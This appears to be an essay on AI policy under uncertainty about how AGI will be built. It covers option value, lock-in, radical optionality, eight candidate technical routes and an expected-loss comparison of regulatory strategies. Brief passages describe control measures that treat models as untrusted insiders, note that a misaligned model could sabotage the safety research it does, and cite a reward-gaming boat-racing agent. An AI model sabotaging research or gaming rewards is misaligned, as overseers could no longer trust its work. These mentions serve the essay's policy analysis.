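# Policy Tools for Steering AI Development When the Route to AGI Is Uncertain

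## What it means to keep options open

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically valuable cognitive work, such as accounting, programming, law and science. RAND Europe (2025) uses nearly the same definition and observes that the idea has moved from speculation to the center of political debate. Governments are already making policy for AGI, although nobody knows which technical method, if any, will produce it. A policy that suits one method may fail under another. Keeping options open means choosing measures today that leave a government able to choose well later, whichever method succeeds.

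### The basic terms

Developers build all of today's leading AI systems by training very large neural networks on human text, images and code, then improving them through reinforcement learning (training by reward) and by using more computation when the systems run. One technical route to AGI is to continue this approach with more chips, more data and bigger models. Another is to use a different kind of learning system. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), forecasts beyond such a change of method are almost uninformative, because it is hard to predict how much energy, computation or data a new method would need. This matters for law because a rule based on the amount of computation assumes that danger rises with computation.

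*Compute* is the computation used to train or run an AI system. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second more than 300 years. Ten thousand such chips would finish it in under twelve days if none of them sat idle. A *frontier developer* is a company that builds the most capable models of its time, such as OpenAI or Anthropic in 2026. A different route to AGI could change which companies belong to that group, because a small laboratory with a better method might reach the frontier without owning a large data center.

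*Option value* is the value of being able to decide later, with better information. Suppose, hypothetically, that AI is equally likely to develop along two routes. A strict licensing rule would prevent harm worth 100 on one route, but on the other it would only destroy benefits worth 60. Imposing the rule today is worth 20 on average (half of 100, minus half of 60). If the government instead waits to see which route AI has taken, it can impose the rule only where it helps. Even if the delay lets a tenth of the harm through, waiting is worth 45 (half of 90). The option to wait and then act therefore adds 25, and the government should be willing to pay up to that much for it. In this example, however, waiting is better only if the government has prepared to act. If a lack of trained staff, good information and legal authority means that it prevents only 30 of the 100, waiting is worth 15, which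 is less than the value of imposing the rule at the start.

*Lock-in* occurs when an early choice becomes too hard to reverse. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a technical form of it, arguing that the current approach to AI development has a head start in expertise and capital over any future rival. The paper cites an estimate that the cost of training frontier systems grew 2.4-fold a year between 2016 and 2024, or roughly a thousandfold in total. As long as this spending keeps producing progress, investors have less reason to back unproven methods that carry more risk and take longer to pay off, though they still have reason to back methods that promise the same gains for less money.

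Lock-in can also be legal, and a decision not to regulate can cause it as easily as a decision to regulate. In June 2025, a US budget bill included a moratorium whose main version would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that only 27 federal bills became law in 2023. If the moratorium had passed, it would therefore probably have stayed in force, with no federal AI law to replace the state laws it blocked.

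### The dilemma of timing

A government that regulates a young technology knows little about it. If it waits, it learns more, but by then companies, customers and other laws have come to depend on the technology as it is. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called this the "dilemma of control", and others now call it the Collingridge dilemma. Evgeny Morozov quotes the original statement in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012): "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and once people see the need, "change has become expensive, difficult and time consuming."

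Collingridge argued for choices that people can easily correct when they turn out to be wrong, because he did not think better forecasting would work. Much of the recent writing on AI and uncertainty offers a version of that advice, whether or not it mentions him.

Legal scholars call a related difficulty the *pacing problem*. Technology often changes faster than legislatures, agencies and courts can adapt. This differs from Collingridge's point, since even a slow technology can become entrenched before anyone understands it. AI presents both difficulties, and Winter and Bullock give reasons to expect the pacing problem to be unusually bad. AI systems may have abilities that their builders do not know about. Engineers at some frontier developers report that current models write a large majority of the code for the next generation, which could make progress faster still. People are also poor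 judges of exponential growth. For over a decade the International Energy Agency predicted that the growth of solar power would level off or fall, while the industry grew by roughly 25% a year. An industry growing at that rate doubles in about three years, so a law that takes three years to write and enforce would apply to an industry twice the size of the one its drafters studied.

Winter and Bullock use the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 as an example of an early rule that went wrong. Congress tried to get ahead of home taping, but the personal computer made the act mostly obsolete almost at once. The US government's hands-off treatment of the early Internet looks better in hindsight. These two selected cases illustrate the risk of regulating early but don't measure it. A note in the same essay mentions the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limited ozone-destroying chemicals, which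 fits the dilemma less neatly. Governments agreed on it after scientists had found the damage, when the chemicals were already in wide use, and it still worked. Late rules can therefore succeed, at least where someone has been measuring the problem and an authority can act on the measurements.

### From a research portfolio to a policy for several routes

Planning for more than one route began as advice about what to fund. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) urged the incoming Trump administration to push frontier models and alternative uses of AI for national security equally, because experts disagreed so deeply about the future of AI that people compared the dispute to a religious schism.

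RAND's "Charting Multiple Courses to Artificial General Intelligence" (April 2025) recommended a portfolio for the race with China that would supplement language models with alternatives, such as neural networks with physics built in and computing modeled on the brain. RAND doubted that ever larger language models would lead to AGI, and the American Enterprise Institute's *A World with Smart AI but Not Human-Level AI* (2025) summarizes its reasons. Models were confident when wrong, seemed to memorize more than they reasoned, and stumbled when someone reworded a simple problem. Good training text was also finite, and energy bills were becoming prohibitive. These doubts were common at the time. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported a 2025 survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up language models was unlikely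 or very unlikely to achieve AGI, although the article defined AGI as learning as well as humans do rather than by the economic definition used here.

RAND's judgments of what models could do are now out of date. Within about a year, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, many of them critical, and RAND had used language models for the main drafting of its *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

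The recommendation to keep a portfolio has held up better than the reasons given for it. A portfolio makes sense as long as nobody can rule out either that scaling will suffice or that it will stall, and so far nobody has. RAND's forecasting review documents serious limits in every family of methods it covers and endorses no forecast. In July 2026, Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* described well-funded researchers who are pursuing other approaches despite the success of scaling so far. They are investing large sums in "world models", which learn how the world behaves by observing it through several senses, and in combining them with reinforcement learning.

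In 2026 several authors applied the idea, previously used for research budgets, to policy. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States try to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes, and leave its decisionmakers as many long-term options as possible, rather than try to win the race to advanced AI or slow it. In RAND's *Maintaining Freedom of Action* (2026), Matt Chessen examines seven standard strategies for superintelligence, including a moratorium, deterrence and acceleration, and finds that each depends on unsettled assumptions. Committing too early or too late closes off options. Both works are about national strategy, while Winter and Bullock ask what the same reasoning means for a regulator.

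### Radical optionality as an argument

Winter and Bullock write about *transformative AI*, which they define as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition is based on AI's effects, whereas AGI is defined by what a system can do. The two might not arrive together, since models well short of AGI could remake whole professions as people learn to use them. The argument has four assumptions.

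1. There is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI within the next ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how society can best capture the benefits while limiting the risks.
3. A technology with such large effects, useful to civilians and militaries alike and important to national security, will inevitably need some government oversight.
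4. Building the institutions for that oversight takes years, so society cannot wait for the technology to arrive before it starts.

Together, the four assumptions make a strong case for holding off on strict rules for now and building the capacity to regulate well later. If transformative AI were impossible, the preparations would be mostly wasted. If its nature were already clear, a government could write the permanent rules today. If it needed no oversight, the government could leave it to the market. And if a competent agency took only a month to set up, waiting to build one would do little harm. In practice, building capacity means collecting information from developers, protecting whistleblowers, testing models, securing them against theft and hiring people who understand them.

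The essay doesn't defend the first assumption, on the grounds that others have argued about it enough. In a shorter restatement, Bullock (2026) extends the period to about fifteen years and asks the reader to grant only a small chance. This makes the assumption easier to accept, but the longer period also makes the fourth assumption somewhat less urgent.

The word "radical" refers to the spending. The essay concedes that keeping options open is a rather moderate idea, but it argues that governments should be willing to put an almost unlimited amount of money, effort and political capital into it, and should worry only about harm to innovation. According to the essay, even if a measure has a 95% chance of being wasted, the remaining 5% would justify its cost a thousand times over. For that to be true, success would have to be worth 20,000 times the outlay. To break even, it need only be worth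 20 times the outlay, but the essay does not estimate the ratio for any particular measure. A finance ministry would want that estimate, if only to decide which of two measures to fund first when the number of qualified people is limited.

The argument depends on the factual claim that some measures raise safety with almost no harm to innovation. This seems plausible for basic reporting duties but less obvious for audits, which Winter and Bullock concede are slightly more burdensome. They also accept that badly designed reporting could become a burden, and they take seriously the worry that a government with more capacity will use it too soon or abuse it.

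The authors expect their measures to become mostly redundant if AI progress levels off, and they expect that real regulation may be needed if transformative AI is imminent and dire risks are appearing. But they name no test for telling when that point has come, and Bullock does not promise that everyone will agree on it. Without a way to know when to regulate, keeping that option open is worth much less than the authors suppose.

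### Two rival starting points

*Permissionless innovation* is the view that developers should be free to build without first asking the government. Adam Thierer and other libertarian writers want the state to enforce existing laws and help industry set voluntary standards. The best case for this rests on the record of regulators and does not require special trust in companies. Winter and Bullock, who do not share the conclusion, think that by making nuclear power so expensive, regulation has probably led to hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution. The victims of a dangerous product can sue and complain to the press, but people who would have gained from a product that never appeared do not know what they missed, so regulators feel little pressure to correct rules that are too strict. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University,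 argues that AI is likely to be among the most important productivity-enhancing innovations of our time, and that better evaluations, monitoring and a more resilient society are enough to deal with the risks.

This confidence usually depends on AI remaining an ordinary technology, which is its weak point. Someone can believe that nuclear power stations are overregulated and still want strict rules for nuclear weapons. If AI acquires comparable military uses, the government will step in whatever its philosophy, and it may do so clumsily if it is unprepared.

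*Precaution* puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must show that a powerful system is safe before building it, much as a drug company must do before selling a medicine. The case is strongest where the possible loss is permanent. Extinction would end every option we might want to keep open, whereas a legislature can repeal a bad rule, though not without some loss. Some scholars argue from expected value that even a tiny chance of an infinite loss outweighs a large chance of any finite gain. It also seems fair to ask the developer for evidence, since it knows the system best and profits from it.

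A strict version of the precautionary principle forbids anything that its developer cannot prove harmless, so it would rule out transformative AI for the foreseeable future. The European Union uses a milder version, which weighs the drawbacks of regulating against the drawbacks of failing to regulate. The Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act invokes this milder version, which Winter and Bullock think may be compatible with their own approach.

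They answer the argument from catastrophe in two ways. First, restraint in democracies might not lower the total risk, because authoritarian states would carry on. Second, the possible gains may be as vast as the losses, for instance if AI prevented a nuclear war or a pandemic. They do not expect rival states to reach a verifiable agreement soon, but one would greatly weaken the first answer. The second is sound, but it does not settle the question, because infinite gains and infinite losses cannot be netted against each other. They then fall back on the rule of thumb that new technologies have usually been good for society in the long run. That record is decent evidence about ordinary harms but much weaker evidence about extinction, since no historical record could include a technology that had killed everyone.

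Bullock suggests that people who favor strict regulation should still prefer radical optionality to the status quo, even if it does not go far enough for them. That is probably right as long as preparation does not become an excuse for never acting. Libertarians have less reason to agree, because they distrust the capacity to regulate itself.

### The order of the work

A government that accepts even part of this argument has several jobs to do, and their order matters. It first lists the routes AI might take and what each would change, then compares policies across those routes without waiting for experts to agree on how likely each one is. It can then decide which developers and models its rules cover, and set up monitoring for danger and for signs that the route is changing. Next it funds research, spreading the money widely enough that safety work does not depend on a single method. The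 rules also need a built-in process for revision. All of this requires staff, secure facilities and rehearsed plans, which take the longest to build, so hiring has to start early, before the full list of tasks is settled. The government should create powers to slow or stop development last, because it first needs to know what would trigger them and who would check their use.

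## Listing the possible routes and what each would change

Routes to AGI that differ greatly in their mathematics can still call for the same law. A government needs to know what inputs each route requires, who could pursue it, what an outsider could see of the work, and which of today's safety methods would carry over.

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes two defenses against a model that acts against its developer's wishes. Developers try to train the model to do what they intend, using other AI systems to help people judge work they could not check alone. In case the training fails, they also treat the model as an untrusted insider, monitoring it and restricting what it can access. To prevent human misuse, they test for dangerous abilities and protect the model's *weights* (the learned numbers that determine its behavior) from theft.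 Training methods depend heavily on how a system learns, much more than access restrictions do.

### More pretraining

In *pretraining*, a neural network reads a stretch of human text and predicts the next word fragment. The training program then adjusts the weights to make the correct fragment slightly more likely. Over many repetitions, the network picks up grammar, facts and some reasoning, because these improve its predictions. Progress follows rough *scaling laws*. When developers multiply the computation by a given factor, and increase the model size and data to match, the error shrinks by a fairly predictable proportion. Early studies found this pattern across six orders of magnitude, so companies can estimate a larger model's error before they pay to train it.

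The inputs are chips, electricity, text and money, in quantities that are hard to hide and that only a few companies and states can afford. But this barrier to entry falls over time. Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, in five years a competitor could match today's best models with about 1/240 of the computation.

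Nobody knows how far pretraining can go. The 2025 paper relies on a study by Sevilla and colleagues, who found no technical obstacle to growing the largest training runs fourfold a year until 2030. The largest run would then use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times as much as GPT-4. High-quality text may run out sooner. *From AGI to ASI* cites an estimate that developers will exhaust the supply later this decade. Models can write more text, but a model that trains naively on its own output tends to stop improving or get worse.

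### More reinforcement learning and more computation at the time of use

After pretraining, developers give the model tasks whose answers software can check, such as writing a program that must pass certain tests. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Transformer credits this method with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use. Developers also let a finished model use more computation on each question, by reasoning at length or by producing many answers and choosing the best. This can partly replace training. In an experiment with AlphaZero, a game-playing program, less training plus a longer search gave the same strength of play. This substitution is a problem for any law that counts only training computation.

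*From AGI to ASI* reports that over the past year, reinforcement learning on synthetic tasks and other late stages of training began to use as much computation as pretraining, and even more. Mostly the same companies do this work in the same data centers, but outsiders can see less of it. The same chips may serve customers in the morning and run synthetic tasks at night, and outsiders can't tell from the power bill which they are doing.

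By autumn 2026, AI systems had proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. They had also translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and had found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel and drafted the patches. They do less well at open-ended work that a program can't grade.

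Today's safety methods suit this route best, because developers designed most of them for it. One weakness is that a model reasoning for long enough might arrive at ideas and goals its safety training never covered. In a 2025 safety paper, DeepMind judged such reasoning too weak to cause this and left the risk for later work, but models have since become much better at reasoning.

### Different kinds of learner

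A *world model* predicts how a situation will change, including in response to an action, so that a system can test a plan before acting on it. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, favors a design that compresses what it observes into an abstract description and predicts how that description will change, rather than predicting every pixel or word. A robot running one such model, Meta's V-JEPA 2, followed commands to move objects it had never seen before. The technology is still young. Oliver Cameron, who runs the start-up Odyssey, told Transformer that general-purpose world models are roughly where language models were at the time of GPT-2. They most lack first-person video of ordinary tasks, and start-ups are paying people to wear cameras while they cook and do laundry.

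Researchers disagree about whether this is a separate route, since a language model might form a world model on its own. In 2022, researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello and found that its internal activity represented the board, which it had never seen. In a later experiment, however, a model learned to give nearly flawless driving directions for New York City, but its internal map was full of impossible routes.

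Another option is for AI systems to *learn from experience*, by trial and error from the start, instead of from human text. AlphaZero mastered chess this way by playing against itself. David Silver, who led DeepMind's reinforcement learning research, has founded Ineffable Intelligence to extend the method to everything else. City AM's *Former Deepmind star lands $1.1bn backing for AI startup* describes its planned "superlearners" as agents that develop new abilities in simulated environments. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round* reports that Silver and the computer scientist Richard Sutton had earlier predicted agents that keep adapting for months or years. This route would mainly need rich simulations and a lot of computation, because machines still learn slowly from experience. Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on the road and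 billions in simulation, whereas a learner driver in Florida needs 50 hours of supervised practice.

Experience learners would probably be harder to make safe. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, argues that language models absorb an approximation of human values from human text, which gives developers a starting point. A system that learns only from reward lacks this. In an early OpenAI experiment, agents in a boat-racing game drove in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), adds that continual learning undermines testing, because a system that fails a dangerous task during a test may later learn to do it.

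*Neurosymbolic* systems join a neural network to explicit rules or logic. In one design, described by the Princeton start-up Lanyon AI (2026), a language model writes a precise specification, and conventional logical software expands it into a program together with a proof that the two match. If the software finds no proof, it produces no program and the model tries again. People can inspect the logical part, which is an advantage for safety, but the proof doesn't show that the specification itself is right. Small teams can build such systems. Another start-up, Unreasonable Labs, uses a similar combination to generate scientific hypotheses, and has presented a strong, light material patterned on a butterfly's wing. When Transformer's journalists gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem, it produced something similar, so the example is poor evidence that the symbolic part added anything.

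*Brain-like* designs would copy the human brain's learning method, which nobody yet understands well enough to reproduce. Byrnes expects this route to need almost no hardware by current standards. If he is right, this route would be the hardest for a government to monitor.

### Many agents, and AI that does AI research

AGI might also come from a group of AI agents that are not generally capable alone. They could divide up work as a company's staff do, under a central planner or through something like a market. *From AGI to ASI* discusses such groups mainly as a way for AGI-level agents to surpass large human organizations, but less capable agents could also gain from working together. The paper notes that specialization among today's agents is often superficial and that most of the gain comes from working in parallel. Parallel work can still achieve a lot. About 10,000 agents found OpenAI's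 fluid-flow proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

Anyone who can pay to run many models could attempt this. If they mixed models from several suppliers, no single supplier would see the whole system. DeepMind's safety paper warns that dangerous abilities could arise from the interaction of components that are each easy to copy. A safeguard built into one component would not help, because an attacker could rebuild that component without it.

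Automated AI research could speed up every other route. A model proposes a change to a training method, writes the code, runs the experiment and keeps what works, and the improved model does the same job better. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes programs and other software scores them. AlphaEvolve has found faster ways to multiply matrices and improved the circuits of production chips. A model's best work can also be used to train its successor. *From AGI to ASI* leaves open whether this loop will accelerate rapidly or stall. Experiments take time and chips, and nobody has a reliable way to score general intelligence once systems surpass the people judging them.

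Automated researchers may find the next route themselves, and this is the important possibility for policymakers. Staff at a frontier developer would probably know first, and outsiders might notice only that new models were arriving faster. The 2025 paper proposes using AI for safety research too, and predicts that both kinds of research will speed up at roughly similar rates for now. But a misaligned model could sabotage the research it does, and safety research designed for one kind of learner might not apply to the next.

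### The routes compared

The answers for brain-like designs are Byrnes's expectations, since nobody has built such a system.

| Route | Inputs | Who could pursue it | What an outsider could see | Safety methods that carry over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More pretraining | Huge amounts of chips, power and text | A few companies and states | Data centers, power contracts, chip purchases | Nearly all |
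| More reinforcement learning and computation at the time of use | Chips, tasks with checkable answers | Frontier developers, and others who build on open models | Total computing capacity, but not its use | Most, though long reasoning may strain them |
| World models | Video, simulations, robots, chips | Well-funded start-ups, chipmakers, frontier developers | Data collection, funding, demonstrations | Access limits and monitoring of actions; tests written for text need replacing |
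| Learning from experience | Simulations, chips, long trial and error | Well-funded start-ups, frontier developers | Cloud contracts, hiring, funding | Access limits; tests go out of date as the system learns |
| Neurosymbolic systems | A language model, logical software, expert knowledge | Small specialist teams | Publications and products | Those for the language model, plus proofs for the logical part |
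| Brain-like designs | One gaming chip and an idea nobody has had yet | Tens of thousands of groups | Papers and shared code, perhaps nothing else | Few |
| Many agents | Access to many models, coordinating software | Anyone who can pay for the computation | Heavy use of model services | Safeguards on each model, but not on what the group does |
| Automated AI research | A strong model, chips for experiments | Frontier developers first | Faster releases | Monitoring and access limits for the AI researchers, perhaps nothing for what they invent |

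Six of the eight routes would probably use large amounts of computation, though for different purposes. The exceptions are neurosymbolic systems, which rely on another developer's language model, and brain-like designs.

### The money behind the alternatives

Investors put billions of dollars into alternative methods in 2026. LeCun's company AMI Labs, which builds world models, had $1.03 billion to spend by June, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). Fei-Fei Li's World Labs, which also builds world models, raised $1 billion in February. On September 28, World Labs (2026) announced that it had agreed to be acquired by the chipmaker AMD and expected the deal to close by the end of the year. AMD is paying about $8.2 billion in shares, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD acquires AI legend Fei-Fei Li's World Labs for $8.2 billion*. Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion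 in April at a $5.1 billion valuation, from investors including Nvidia and Google, and Odyssey raised $310 million. Neurosymbolic companies raised much smaller amounts, such as Unreasonable Labs' $13.5 million in March and Lanyon's $10.6 million in August.

These six companies raised about $3.5 billion between them. Anthropic alone had committed to spend $518 billion on cloud services, computing and infrastructure over the coming years, according to a draft prospectus described in Newcomer's *Anthropic's IPO Can't Wait Forever*. That is about 150 times as much, although it compares future spending with money already raised.

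The best-funded alternatives also rely on data centers. Ineffable chose Google Cloud's Nvidia Vera Rubin chips to build its superlearners (Adshead, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*), and World Labs said it joined AMD partly to get closer to the hardware. In September, Ineffable also named six new "cofounders", including veterans of Google DeepMind (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). A regulator could have followed all of this in the business press but would have learned much less about whether the methods work, since Ineffable has no product and probably won't have one for some time.

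### Will the current approach continue?

DeepMind's safety paper assumes that developers will keep using the current approach for the foreseeable future, and offers detailed evidence up to 2030. It makes this assumption partly because nobody can design safety measures without some picture of how developers will build AI, and because measures for the current approach need to be ready in case AGI comes early. The paper then answers two objections.

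One objection is that progress will stall. DeepMind replies that growth in computation, data and algorithmic efficiency drove past progress, that these inputs can plausibly keep growing at their historical rates, and that more of them should keep producing more capable systems. Events since 2025 have supported this reply. The other objection is that a new method will displace the current one. DeepMind cites lock-in and the lack of a mature rival. No rival has emerged as of late 2026, despite the new funding. But DeepMind concedes that this argument is not decisive, because new methods have often displaced old ones in the history of science.

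If DeepMind is wrong about the wall, little harm would follow, because many of the dangers would lose their relevance along with much of the safety research. Being wrong about displacement would be worse, because AI would keep getting more powerful while many of DeepMind's plans no longer applied to it. The company says it would then have to fundamentally rethink its approach.

The assumption is also easier to satisfy than it sounds, because the paper defines the current approach broadly, as scaling up computation and data, using learning and search to turn them into ability, and finding more efficient algorithms. Its examples include deep reinforcement learning with search, the family of methods that Silver is now pursuing. A system would fall clearly outside the definition only if it did very little learning or emulated a particular human brain. *From AGI to ASI* also treats longer memory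 and continual learning as evolutions of the current approach, but it lists pretraining by reinforcement learning, explicit world models and brain-inspired chips among possible *paradigm shifts*. By the 2025 definition, then, the current approach could continue while safety methods that depend on human text stopped working. A government that wants to know whether its rules still fit should therefore examine the methods themselves.

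*From AGI to ASI* reports a fairly broad consensus that today's recipe needs additions before it can reach AGI. It predicts that a true shift away from that recipe, if one happens, will come when such additions stop helping. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, gives roughly even odds that one or two big ideas are still missing. Those ideas could add to today's recipe or replace it, so his estimate is little help in judging whether today's safety methods will still apply.

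### A route that could be cheap and sudden

Byrnes believes that language models will never scale to superintelligence, but that another kind of AI that needs far less compute will. Byrnes regards the human cortex as more or less a single learning algorithm, repeated across 100 million similar units. The design of the whole brain has to fit in a fairly small genome, and not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people invented farming, computers and rockets all with the same brain design. Byrnes infers that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that somebody will eventually discover, probably in 5 to 25 years.

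Byrnes estimates that AGI built this way would run on about one consumer gaming chip, and that training it on similar hardware might take a couple of weeks. Once the method did anything clearly relevant to AGI, superintelligence would be at most two years and perhaps 30 person-years of research away. The *AI 2027* scenario, which assumes language models, puts the same gap at millions of person-years. Byrnes attributes the difference to how the systems learn. Language models get human knowledge easily by imitation and then struggle to go beyond it, while a learner like AlphaZero has to reach human level unaided and by then has what it needs to continue. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could train such systems, so monitoring every large data center would help only a little. The public might never see an early version, because the developers would still be testing it when it became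 superintelligent.

An obvious objection is that someone would have found such a method already. Byrnes replies that valuable ideas can go undiscovered for a long time, and gives as examples wheeled suitcases and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem in number theory with a $1 million prize. The hypothesis was proved in November 2026 with the help of AI. That fits Byrnes's point about undiscovered ideas, but it makes Byrnes's reply to another objection, that language models will discover the new method themselves, less convincing. Byrnes answers that these models will remain ordinary research aids, comparable to a search engine.

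Some steps of the argument are weaker than others. The brain shows that an efficient general learner is possible, but not that people will find the algorithm soon or that it will need little computing hardware. Byrnes presents the hardware figure as a guess and does not defend it in the essay. Waymo's millions of miles and Ineffable's rented chips suggest that today's experience learners are far less efficient than the brain, although Byrnes could say that they use the wrong algorithm too. The prediction of a sudden climb relies on AlphaZero, but AlphaZero played games with fixed rules and a clear winner, and starting a company or running a laboratory has neither. I would not build a whole policy on this scenario, but a government that monitors only large data centers would have no warning if Byrnes were right.

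### How soon might a replacement come?

Scott Alexander also warns that a new method could come soon, but his argument is much simpler. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), he grants the skeptics' claim that AGI needs a new approach and estimates how long one will take to arrive. He uses *Lindy's law*, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue.

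The formula follows from assuming that we are observing an approach at a random point in its life, so the fraction of its life that has passed is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. An approach that has lasted *t* years will last at least *s* more only if that fraction is no greater than *t*/(*t* + *s*), so the chance of this is also *t*/(*t* + *s*). The chance of replacement within *s* years is therefore *s*/(*t* + *s*), which reaches 25% when *s* = *t*/3. Transformers, the network design behind today's language models, date from 2017. With *t* = 9, their chance of replacement reaches 25% after 3 years and 50% after 9, and they have a 25% chance of lasting at least another 27 years. For deep learning as a whole, which Alexander dates from 2010, the chance of replacement reaches 25% after a little over 5 years.

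The three-year figure changes only moderately with the shape of the curve. If the yearly risk of replacement were constant and the median still 9 years, the 25% point would come after 3.7 years. If the risk started at zero and rose steadily, because new methods need time to mature, the 25% point would come after 5.8 years.

The starting date matters far more. Alexander's list of landmarks also includes multilayer networks in 1967 and models that reason at length in 2024. The 25% point is almost 20 years away if we count from 1967, but 8 months away if we count from 2024. The formula can't determine which date to use, because that depends on how much of the current approach AGI would have to replace, which is disputed.

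The assumption of a random moment is also doubtful. In 2018, when transformers were a year old, the formula would have given them an 8 in 9 chance of being replaced by 2026. One miss does not refute a probabilistic forecast, but it shows the weakness of forecasting from age alone. Alexander expects the next approach to come sooner than the formula suggests because, although the easy discoveries may be gone, the number of researchers has grown very fast and AI is starting to add to it. However, Alexander accepts that frontier developers won't risk a new approach while scaling still works.

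A new approach would also take time to become AGI. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. Alexander replies that developers spent most of that time scaling up and now have the hardware. His reply is plausible for a method that runs well on existing chips, but less so for one that needs data nobody has collected, such as years of first-person video. The estimate is most useful for countering complacency. Even someone certain that language models cannot become AGI has little reason to put the chance of a replacement within five years near zero.

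Alexander and Byrnes disagree most about who would build the replacement for language models. If scaling stalls, Alexander expects a few months of confusion, after which the frontier developers adopt one of the existing proposals and continue from where language models stopped. Governments would then be dealing with the same companies and data centers, though perhaps with different safety methods. Byrnes expects the decisive work to come from researchers who are now publishing experiments on toy models, and no current AI rule would bring them to a government's attention.

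## Comparing policies when the odds are disputed

The experts a government could consult disagree about how likely each route to AGI is. Google DeepMind plans for the current approach to continue, while Byrnes expects a brain-like method to overtake it. Decision theorists have several methods for comparing policies in such cases. Only some require an agreed probability, and different methods can lead to different policy choices on the same facts.

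### How far the forecasts have moved

RAND's 2026 review of AGI forecasts shows that predicted dates have moved much earlier in a short time. In a large 2022 survey, AI researchers' median estimate gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2060. A year later the date was 2047. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for AGI fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, although the site's criteria are easier to meet than most definitions of AGI. A few forecasters have moved their dates later. *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025. RAND takes the general shift seriously because surveys, prediction markets and models of computing growth all show it. But it notes that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so they could all be making the same mistake.

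Much of the disagreement comes from definitions. When the 2023 survey asked about the full automation of labor instead, the median date was 2116, 69 years later. RAND separates three events that people often treat as one: a system with the ability exists, companies use it widely, and society changes measurably. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. In wargames held in 2024, participants' policy advice varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had. Officials should therefore decide which event matters for a given policy before asking when it will happen.

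Nobody can yet score these forecasts, but a narrower question shows how far informed people can differ. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of the experts put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. AI solved one in 2026. One result does not show which experts forecast better in general, but a government could have received either number from a qualified adviser a year before the event. RAND advises using forecasts as defense planners use scenarios, to choose which situations to prepare for without waiting for agreement on how likely each one is.

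### Expected loss

The standard way to compare policies is to multiply the loss in each possible case by the probability of that case, add up the results, and choose the policy with the lowest total. The following example, which uses invented numbers, extends the earlier example of option value by assigning a probability to the government noticing the danger in time.

Suppose that a dangerous route to AGI opens with probability *p* = 0.2 and, if nothing stops it, does harm *H* = 100. A strict rule costs *C* = 10. If the government writes the rule now, before anyone has seen the route, the rule fits the danger with chance *m* = 0.5. If it doesn't fit, the government pays for the rule and suffers the harm anyway. The government could instead spend *k* = 1 on capacity, meaning staff, monitoring and legal authority, and impose the rule only when it sees danger. It spots a real danger in time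 with chance *d* = 0.7. If the route stays closed, it raises a false alarm with chance *f* = 0.1 and imposes the rule for nothing. A rule written after the danger has appeared always fits. The expected losses are:

- Rule now: *C* + *p*(1 − *m*)*H* = 10 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 20
- Do nothing: *pH* = 0.2 × 100 = 20
- Capacity first: *k* + *p*(*dC* + (1 − *d*)*H*) + (1 − *p*)*fC* = 1 + 0.2 × (7 + 30) + 0.8 × 0.1 × 10 = 9.2

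The capacity-first policy costs less than half as much as either alternative, because the government seldom has to pay for the rule, and when it does pay, the rule works. A rule written now would cost 10 even if it were certain to fit.

This advantage depends heavily on *d*. Each fall of ten percentage points in *d* adds 1.8 to the cost of capacity first, and at *d* = 0.1 all three options cost 20. A better rule also raises the *d* that capacity first needs to be the best option. If *m* is 0.8, adopting a rule now costs 14 and is the lowest-cost option whenever *d* is below about 0.43. A government could easily fall below that figure, since *d* is the chance that someone notices the danger and the government then acts on it in time. If an agency has an 80% chance of noticing the danger and the government has a 50% chance of then passing the rule in time, *d* is only 0.4.

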